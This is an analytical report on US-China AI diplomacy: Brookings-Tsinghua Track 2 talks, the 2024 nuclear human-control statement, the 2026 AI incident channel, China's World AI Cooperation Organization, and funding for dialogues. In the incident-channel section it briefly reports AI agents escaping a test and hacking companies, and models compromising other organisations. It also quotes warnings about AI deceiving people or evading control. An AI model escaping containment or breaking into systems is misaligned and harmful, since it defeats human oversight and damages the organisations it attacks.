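Talks between the United States and China require agreement from only two governments, the two that matter most for frontier AI. They are also a good test of whether unofficial dialogue helps produce official agreement. Experts from the two countries had been discussing military AI for four years when their presidents agreed to official talks in November 2023. Those discussions may have helped a little with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but there is no good evidence that they produced the 2026 channel for reporting AI incidents.

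### What the experts discussed

The main Track 2 channel links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. Participants described its history at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Brookings approached CISS's chair, a former vice foreign minister, at a forum in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. They met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the talks.

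Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how military AI could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among its most useful products. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to neglect safety itself, and the memos showed each team that the other understood them. Abraham and colleagues call for this kind of common knowledge, though so far it exists only among experts.

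The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident and nobody could tell which country was at fault. Some of the first scenarios included nuclear weapons. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai cybersecurity researcher, remembered almost everyone insisting on keeping a human in the loop. The teams then wrote a glossary, published in August 2024, because they had found that they understood terms such as "meaningful human control" differently.

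Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, believes the talks built trust among the experts, but she admits that political tension limited their progress.

There are many other channels. Concordia AI counted twelve Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk, and a separate Track 1.5 dialogue has met three times since 2023. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a closed meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the first official talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part, wanted such meetings to inform the discussion of autonomous weapons and of AI in nuclear command. Technology executives and retired officials have also met, sometimes in secret. *MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, reports that participants in those meetings complained that the technical experts they needed were often missing.

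### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the American account promised government talks on the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese account only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation. Days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents were about to pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). They announced no such ban.

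The official talks in Geneva the following May went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue throughout, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation.

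The Geneva meeting in May 2024 casts doubt on the idea that Track 2 talks prepare governments for official ones. The experts had been meeting for more than four years, and a month before Geneva their leaders had offered advice in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They also knew something about the disagreement that derailed the meeting. Hass has said that his Chinese colleagues were more doubtful than the Americans that AI would match human abilities soon, or at all. If he had noticed this before the meeting, the American delegation badly needed to hear it. But the mismatched delegations were also part of the problem, and experts can't choose whom a government sends.

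In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

### Who can take credit for the nuclear statement

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side of the Brookings dialogue, said that human control of nuclear launches was one of the points the two teams had agreed on, and that he was "proud" the presidents had endorsed it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the stronger claim that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision. Forrest thought the progress came from the glossary.

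All this testimony comes from the organisers and a funder, so it should count as roughly one source. Forrest's version also has a problem with dates. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have been working on it by about November 2023, nine months before the glossary came out.

Sullivan is probably the best American witness, and he does not credit the unofficial talks. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls Track 2 discussions valuable but no substitute for contact between governments. His not crediting the talks isn't decisive, because he has his own negotiation to be proud of, and because officials like Track 2 partly for the chance to deny any connection with it. David Edelman, another Brookings participant and former official, says it gives governments "total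 deniability".

Other outsiders proposed the same thing. A Brookings article from January 2024, which the Longterm Wiki summarises, recommended that the official talks cover human control of nuclear weapons, and CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, supported an agreement on it that April. Officials were already negotiating by then, so neither publication can have given them the idea. The private discussions that began in 2019 could have. But governments can also influence Track 2 talks. Kahl, who led the American team after serving as under secretary of defense, may have brought his government's view to the dialogue.

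The unofficial talks are more likely to have mattered in Beijing. Sullivan says that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. China would show that it differed from Russia by agreeing. A Chinese expert who had heard Americans discuss the subject for years might have assured a minister that the proposal wasn't a trap. She would be more believable than an American diplomat, just as Soviet physicists may have been more persuasive than Robert McNamara on missile defence. This account is only plausible. A report from the Tsinghua centre to China's foreign ministry, written before the negotiation ended, would be evidence for it, but none has come to light.

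Sullivan's account also qualifies MacCarthy and Schonander's argument that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They are probably right that neither country changed its nuclear policy. But if Sullivan is right about Russia, the public statement had a small diplomatic downside for China, which makes it slightly more meaningful than a statement with no downside.

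### How official talks resumed in 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met the heads of America's largest banks and left worried about the banks' vulnerabilities.

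After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026), but they took about four months to begin. In September it was still unclear whether they would happen. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. A White House official said no such meeting was planned, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*.

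On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent then announced that the dialogue existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later, both governments published almost identical sentences about the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

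The agreement that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting in November is much less solid than the Lima nuclear agreement, because no written statement included it. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the official account of that meeting would include the nuclear agreement, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither country has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work.

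Bessent's words also leave the agreement's scope unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck would break the first rule but probably not the second. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which rule Xi accepted.

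### Where the incident channel came from

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes of the incident channel.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Xi and his foreign minister appear to favour an emergency line for AI at Woodside |
| January 2024 | A Brookings article recommends sharing information about AI incidents |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| May 2026 | American officials explore an emergency channel before the Beijing summit |
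| July 2026 | Two think-tank researchers propose a notification channel |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent says the United States has proposed a notification system |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce an incident channel |

The closest match is the July proposal, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which suggested a voluntary channel for sharing urgent facts about events such as malfunctions and model thefts. Civilian agencies would run it, and neither country would use it to assign blame. Just before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, set notification procedures and review incidents. They modelled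 it on an existing dialogue about military encounters at sea.

These proposals came from think tanks, not from a Track 2 dialogue, although the researchers may well have discussed them with Chinese colleagues. Officials had the basic idea first. An emergency line came up at Woodside before any of these publications, and American officials returned to it in May 2026, two months before Elmgren and Koh wrote. The researchers could still have influenced the details, but the governments have published almost none of them. If the final procedures put civilian agencies in charge and leave out attacks attributed to a state, as Elmgren and Koh recommended, there will be a stronger case that the two influenced them.

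There is little sign that people from the unofficial talks brought the idea to officials. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, welcomed the American proposal within a day and said it required only shared vulnerabilities, not trust. His reaction suggests that Chinese experts were ready for the idea, which is useful, but it came after Bessent had made the proposal. In an article Tsinghua CISS published that month, Xiao Qian wrote that China had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the talks and had left the Americans to propose many of the topics.

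The incidents of summer 2026 are a more convincing cause. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations the same month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists further cases, including ones involving Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Moonshot case probably mattered to Beijing, because it showed that a Chinese model could cause an incident too. The summer's incidents help explain why an incident channel was ready to announce in September, although they can't explain why the presidents agreed to talk in May.

 

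Company leaders' calls for a slowdown are a weaker explanation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who both run competing companies, agreed with him. But Reuters had already reported the planned talks on 4 September, and neither government accepted the request, with Trump rejecting a slowdown. Amodei had also asked the United States to keep advanced chips from China, and China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). At most, the essay made it more embarrassing for the presidents to meet and announce nothing.

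The governments' own interests may be enough to explain the agreement. Both fear that criminals or terrorists will get hold of powerful models, and a voluntary channel requires little of them and slows neither country down. After Mythos and the July break-ins, they would very probably have agreed to something similar even if the experts had never met.

### Delay, intelligence and promises nobody can check

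Sceptics think talks mainly benefit China. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind, as many in Washington now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* interprets Xi's wider summit diplomacy as an attempt to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

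If the talks were meant to delay restrictions, they have not worked very well. Twelve days before the New York meeting, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Udinmwen notes that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the time of the Shenzhen agreement. To show that the talks caused delay, a critic would need to find a restriction that officials had ready but postponed to protect the dialogue.

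The objection about verification is stronger. Sullivan points out that governments can count missiles but can hardly count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command software, so each has to rely on the other's interest in keeping humans in charge. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the promise did not last. The former diplomat Jay Kimmel writes in ChinaTalk that neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

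An incident channel may also fail when it is needed. Elmgren and Koh write that nobody answered American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft in 2001. The telephone line between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for an AI system that is spreading across networks.

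Former officials reply that the United States learns from talks too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who said that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. This is a fair answer to people who see only concessions. But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, and American sceptics fear that China wants to use the talks to learn the same about the United States. China may have more to learn, because its companies publish most of their models while the leading American companies keep theirs secret. If each delegation suspects the other of collecting intelligence, both will share less information.

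Edelman's defence of Track 2 is more modest. He says officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, so outsiders can explore ideas that governments are free to ignore. He is probably right, but the outsiders may misjudge what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former officials and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and fixing flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel chose the participants largely from his own contacts, so the poll is only suggestive.

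### The five tests

| Test | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it costly? | Slightly, for China's relations with Russia | Not until a government reports an embarrassing incident |
| Was it new? | The public statement was new for China, but the policy probably wasn't | Officials had considered an emergency line since 2023 |
| Does it trace to unofficial talks? | Organisers say so, but the best-placed official doesn't | Similar proposals exist, with no known borrowing |
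| Are there good rival explanations? | Yes, official negotiation and each country's own interest | Yes, Mythos, the summer incidents and shared fears |
| Has it lasted? | Neither government is known to have disowned it | It is too new to judge |

The nuclear principle also has some support outside diplomacy. The American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. A president who wanted to abandon the principle would therefore have to deal with Congress as well as the Chinese government.

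The incident channel needs people who can use it. If a Chinese official calls to report that a model has escaped, someone in Washington has to answer, understand the problem and know which company to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Elmgren and Koh wanted the American government's AI testing centre to provide the technical knowledge, but the centre is now tiny.

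## China's World AI Conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

While its officials were negotiating with Washington, China was building its own forum. The World AI Conference has met in Shanghai every year since 2018, and just before the 2026 meeting 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization there. Chinese leaders now use the conference to talk about keeping AI under human control. But most of the safety measures presented there began before the conference took them up, and the new organisation has so far promised its members far more help with using AI than with making it safe.

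### A trade fair with heads of state

Most visitors come for the exhibition. More than 400,000 people attended in 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that over 1,100 companies took part and that Huawei showed a powerful new computing system. The foreign ministry and four other national agencies organise the event with the city government, and they run a diplomatic programme alongside the exhibition. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among the guests.

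The conference has quickly become more important politically. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that nobody as senior as the premier attended before 2024. Premier Li Qiang attended in 2024 and 2025, and President Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026, according to DW. Since 2024 Chinese ministers have also met their foreign counterparts at the conference. The 2025 meeting brought together more than 30 countries and international organisations but had no immediate results.

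The conference is also a forum on AI governance. In 2025 it included over 100 smaller sessions, and Concordia counted 16 on safety and governance, one more than the year before. Concordia follows the subject closely, but it has some interest in the event looking important because it hosted one of those sessions and co-wrote a safety framework released at the conference.

### From a declaration to an agreement

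China wanted an international body for AI before it proposed one in Shanghai. In October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit, its foreign ministry supported discussing such an institution within the UN, according to MIRI. The 2024 conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which also treated the UN as the main channel. Its section on safety emphasized data security and privacy. Chinese policy often combines safety and security, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both.

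In July 2025 Li proposed a world organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. Geopolitechs (2025) translates all 13 points. The tenth covers safety and proposes risk assessments, systems for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response, and research to make AI easier to interpret. Other points suggest safety standards for open-source communities and mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms.

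These proposals are close to what many safety researchers want, but Concordia points out that the plan names no government body to carry them out. The conference also issued the plan under its own name, so it carries less authority than a central government document, although the foreign ministry published it too.

| Date | Text or speech | Place of safety in it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | One of five sections |
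| July 2025 | Action Plan | One of 13 points, with related proposals in others |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the new organisation | One of three objectives |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech to the conference | One of four themes |

Counting headings is a crude measure, but it suggests that safety has been a regular part of China's proposals but never the main one. The other headings mostly concern access, innovation and a bigger role for developing countries.

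The new organisation also differs from what China first asked for. The Action Plan, like the 2024 declaration, treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance, but Caixin Global (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system. Its founders agreed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. A separate body can start work without waiting for all 193 UN members to agree. It also probably gives China, as host, more influence over the staff and agenda than it would have in a UN agency.

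### The organisation in December 2026

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. The first 29 signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The organization had 38 founding members by November, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

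The agreement is probably not yet in force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), which made China the first country to do so. Agreements of this kind usually take effect only after several members have ratified them. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of preparations to set up the organisation. No budget or scale of membership fees is known.

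RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a news item from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's objectives as more international cooperation, wider access to AI, and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy systems. The main functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Harmonised standards could help with safety if they covered tests for dangerous abilities, but would mainly help companies sell abroad if they covered only data formats and connections between products.

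The Chinese government emphasises access. In November the spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Xi's most concrete promise in July was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). If the 38 founding members shared these equally, each would get about 26 a year. That is modest, but outsiders can count the places, and a course that taught officials how to test models could also improve safety.

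Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their July discussion called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The participants also said few senior people had signed and few African countries had joined. Those criticisms look too harsh, since Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the first 29, before Togo, Sudan and Tanzania joined.

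The participants' claims about commitments were better supported. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, three weeks before it signed the agreement in Shanghai. A country that can join both rival groups within a month has probably not given up much to join either. Membership will become stronger evidence of commitment if it later brings fees or reporting duties.

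No Western country has signed, which limits what the organisation can do about frontier AI. Its members could agree on strict rules for training advanced models without affecting any American developer. They could do more about open-weight models, because many of the best ones are Chinese and people in the member countries are likely to use them.

### What changed inside China

In 2025 the conference devoted one of its main sessions to safety for the first time. Readers can use Concordia's reporting to compare what happened there with steps that Chinese officials, researchers and companies had already taken.

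| Measure | Earlier step | At the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Security checks on public chatbots | Compulsory since August 2023 | The 2025 Action Plan proposes shared testing |
| Ethics reviews of AI research | Trial rules since December 2023 | Officials announce a pilot in 2026 |
| Company safety pledge | 17 companies sign in December 2024 | A revised version in 2025, with five more companies |
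| China AI Safety and Development Association | Launched around the Paris summit in February 2025 | Holds its first big public event in 2025 |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Xi asks the Politburo for them in April 2025 | Appear in the 2025 plan and Xi's 2026 speech |

The conference's recent diplomacy has had little influence on China's testing requirements. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These assessments mostly check for illegal or politically unacceptable content, so they give regulators little information about cyber or biological dangers. In 2026 officials promised to speed up work on key standards and to pilot ethics reviews, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). If those standards require tests for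 severe risks, that would be a bigger change than anything the conference has produced so far.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which ran the 2025 safety session, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It appeared at the Paris summit five months earlier, so the Shanghai conference did not create it. (MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, also before the conference.) At the session, Huo Fupeng, from China's state planning agency, said publicly that institutions had set up the association with government support. No official had confirmed this before, so foreign institutes now know a little more about whom they are dealing with.

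The companies' written commitments changed slightly. At the safety session, organisers released a new version of the companies' domestic pledge. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now covers preventing frontier risks and assessing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but it doesn't define those risks, and the new version no longer mentions AI agents or robots. A seventh commits companies to take part in international dialogues.

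The government think tank behind the pledge also published summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry it out. Concordia found them too general to give much insight into any one company. The think tank had started collecting them in March, four months before the conference, so it would probably have published something similar even without the conference.

The strongest evidence of the conference's influence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the 2024 conference, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, first presented his argument that safety should improve as fast as capability, and the laboratory released its risk framework at the 2025 conference. The conference may have given researchers a deadline, as the Paris summit did for the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. But the ideas in the framework came largely from the scientists' dialogues and Western company policies.

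Officials and researchers also gave warnings at the conference that they had not given in public before. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, warned that AI systems could exceed human control once they run their own training. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the think tank behind the pledge, said that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Yu's warning matters more than most because his institute helps to evaluate AI systems and write standards. Zheng had already briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, in April 2025, so the government seems to have heard from him before he spoke at the conference.

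The private meetings around the conference may have mattered more than the speeches. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control, met a Politburo member and a vice minister of science during his 2025 visit. The official accounts don't list the dangers they discussed. That week, Concordia, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua's security centre and others held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, 14 months before Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel. The workshop's rules kept the speakers anonymous, and no known document links it to the channel. Knowing whether any officials attended could help researchers trace the channel's origins.

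### Xi's words on losing control

In his 2026 speech, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" of AI. He called for laws, technological monitoring, and systems for early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI. This was stronger than Li's statement a year earlier that humans should control AI, and Xi is more powerful than Li.

Sceptics see the speech mainly as a bid for influence. Caixin describes the new organisation as part of Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards and infrastructure. One analyst who attended told Fortune that Xi was presenting China as a reliable partner for developing countries, and that China would not let America monopolise the technology. Xi's promises fit this reading well, since he offered training to potential partners but announced no new limit on Chinese developers. Countries that use Chinese models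 and learn from Chinese instructors may later prefer Chinese standards.

A more hopeful reading is that Xi's language helps people who want stricter safety measures, because a Chinese researcher who proposes testing for loss of control can now quote the president. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua's security centre, cites Xi's remark about human control and then argues for continuous testing by independent third parties, which Xi did not ask for. Dong also concedes that a safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance.

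The article shows how a researcher can use the speech, but it doesn't show that the speech made the article possible. Prominent Chinese scientists had been warning about extreme risks for years. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Dong also accuses the United States of using terms such as "safety case" to protect its own companies, an argument that Chinese officials would probably welcome with or without the speech. Better evidence would be a less famous researcher who won funding for work on loss of control after first being turned down.

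In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to speed up AI legislation and to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. His list in Shanghai 15 months later was almost identical, so the speech was not purely for foreigners. Having given his own officials the same message makes it more likely that he means what he says, but less likely that the conference changed his mind.

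There is at least one sign that Chinese diplomatic language on AI can have effects at home. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework on AI risks, including loss of control, and presented it as a way to implement the foreign ministry's 2023 initiative. But Chinese officials routinely cite their leaders' initiatives, so the committee might have written the framework without this one. The initiative also did not come from the Shanghai conference.

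Foreign governments can also quote Xi's speech. If China is slow to report a serious accident through the new incident channel, an American diplomat can point out that Xi asked for early warning and emergency response. But the diplomat can do little more than embarrass him. The speech hardly ties Xi's hands in Fearon's sense, because he faces no competitive election and senior party members seem very unlikely to turn on him over AI safety.

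MIRI wants international limits on AI and chose quotations that make China look willing to cooperate, so its collection should be read with some care. The quotations do show that Chinese officials have said similar things since at least 2023, while American officials changed their position between Harris's speech and Vance's. Consistency is easier when the same leaders stay in power, and none of these statements has yet required China to give up anything it wanted. Tanner and colleagues report that participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI, and whether recent American models had already begun to change their minds.

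### Applying the five tests

The organisation is new and clearly came out of the conference, where Li proposed it and governments signed the agreement a year later. But Xi also promoted the idea at a Pacific leaders' summit in 2025, and China would very likely have launched it elsewhere if the conference had not existed. China will spend some money on hosting a headquarters and training thousands of people, but neither China nor any other member is known to have given up anything for safety. The organisation is still being set up, so it is too early to tell whether it will last.

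The conference's effect inside China is probably real but small. It brought five more companies into the domestic pledge, gave researchers a deadline for publishing and let foreign scientists meet senior officials. None of this required much sacrifice, and domestic policy already under way explains most of the other changes. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also noticed Chinese companies moving towards staged releases of their models, but attributed this to commercial pressure.

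Progress on the Action Plan's proposal for mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms would be a better measure of the new organisation than the number of members it attracts. If members agreed on a test for dangerous abilities, and a Chinese company then delayed releasing a model that had failed it, the organisation would have changed the behaviour of at least one frontier developer.

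## What funders pay for dialogues and what else the money could buy

Governments pay for summits, while unofficial dialogues depend mostly on a few private donors. The dialogues are fairly cheap. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000. But donors have published very little about whether the sessions achieved anything, so the case for funding them rests largely on guesses about small probabilities.

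### Who pays

Three funders made most of the grants in the table. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends grants to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The third, Founders Pledge, lists its recent grants in its *2025 Impact Report*. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists two more, both for IDAIS.

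| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Good Ventures | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Not given | Work on AI policy |
| Safe AI Forum | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $580,000 | 2024 | General support |
| IDAIS | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $500,000 | 2024 | General support |
| IDAIS | Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | The dialogues |
| IDAIS | Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support |
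| Brookings | Founders Pledge | $100,000 | Not given | US-China AI dialogue |
| INHR and a Chinese partner | Founders Pledge | €115,000 | Not given | A session on AI and biological risks |
| INHR | Founders Pledge | $200,000 | 2025 | US-China talks on biosecurity and advanced AI |
| CNAS | Founders Pledge | $250,000 | 2025 | Talks between American, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese experts |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Founders Pledge | $140,000 | 2025 | Planning US-China talks on AGI |
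| Brookings and Hoover | Founders Pledge | $50,000 | 2025 | Briefing officials on existing talks |

The grants to the Safe AI Forum and IDAIS come to about $2.7 million, or $540,000 for each of the five meetings. That is well above Founders Pledge's estimate for a session, but the money also pays for the Forum's staff and research. The total may be incomplete. Founders Pledge recommends that donors support FAR.AI for its role in the dialogues, but doesn't say how much they have given. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also omits some grantees for confidentiality.

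Less is known about funding for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. No figures have been found for what the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for its Foreign Policy program to organize Track II dialogues* records a $270,000 grant to Brookings that began in October 2019, the month the two teams first met. But the grant's stated purpose doesn't mention AI, so the money may have gone to other talks with China.

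Summits cost far more than dialogues. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million (roughly $35 million) on the Bletchley summit, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed many new projects and organisations, gave away about the same amount in more than 820 grants after 2017, by EA Funds' count. The money would also cover about five months of the British AI Security Institute's present budget. The department disclosed only a total, so outsiders can't tell how much went on the venue and security.

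### The funders' reasons

Founders Pledge's fund for catastrophic risks favours "high-leverage hits-based interventions", according to Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*. A hits-based donor accepts that most grants will achieve little, as long as a few achieve a great deal. In Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the member Erik Byrenius compares his giving to venture investing, with "bold, evidence-informed bets where a few successes can change the world". But unlike a venture investor, who eventually learns which companies succeeded, someone who pays for a private dialogue may never find out whether it worked.

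Funders also want people to know each other before a crisis. Founders Pledge funded planning by the Institute for Security and Technology so that talks could begin "before crises make such conversations impossible". Founders Pledge's best example is from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former American official told Founders Pledge that the Chinese first raised this fear in unofficial dialogues. Word then reached the Pentagon, and its leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This account comes from one anonymous person and doesn't involve AI, but it describes a specific message that reached people who acted on it.

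Another reason to fund dialogues is that governments may not do the work themselves. Founders Pledge writes of "pathways for cooperation that governments won't build alone" and calls outside experts' help a "diplomatic subsidy". The experts have time for technical problems that busy officials neglect. This argument was stronger before September 2026, while Washington and Beijing still had no regular official dialogue on AI.

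Founders Pledge thinks the strongest reason to fund dialogues is that they can alert influential people in several countries to a danger at once. A foreign foundation can't easily pay for policy advocacy in China, but it can pay for a meeting that Chinese scientists with government contacts attend. Founders Pledge won't fund dialogues with no route to policymakers, and suggests that experts who only want to solve technical problems hold a scientific conference instead.

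### Renewals with little explanation

No funder appears to have published its reasons for refusing to support dialogues. The Packard Foundation halved its support for IDAIS in 2026 without saying why. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Forum and its dialogues $1.08 million in 2024, but neither appears in its 2025 or 2026 rounds, perhaps because the Forum didn't apply. According to the fund's *Initiative Committee* page, a small group that included anonymous voters chose the $500,000 grant on its own initiative, but the page gives no reasons for individual grants.

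The fund is still interested in China. Its grants to the Oxford China Policy Lab rose from $219,000 in 2024 to at least $1.39 million in 2026, partly because a second donor joined. So the missing grants are weak evidence that anyone judged the dialogues a failure.

Founders Pledge funded INHR again in 2025 and called INHR's work "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international conversations about AI and biology, but published no calculation to support this. Elsewhere, Founders Pledge admits that it has only partly validated its theories of how dialogues work. The renewed funding shows that a well-informed donor was satisfied, but not that any official did something new.

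### Costs that the grants leave out

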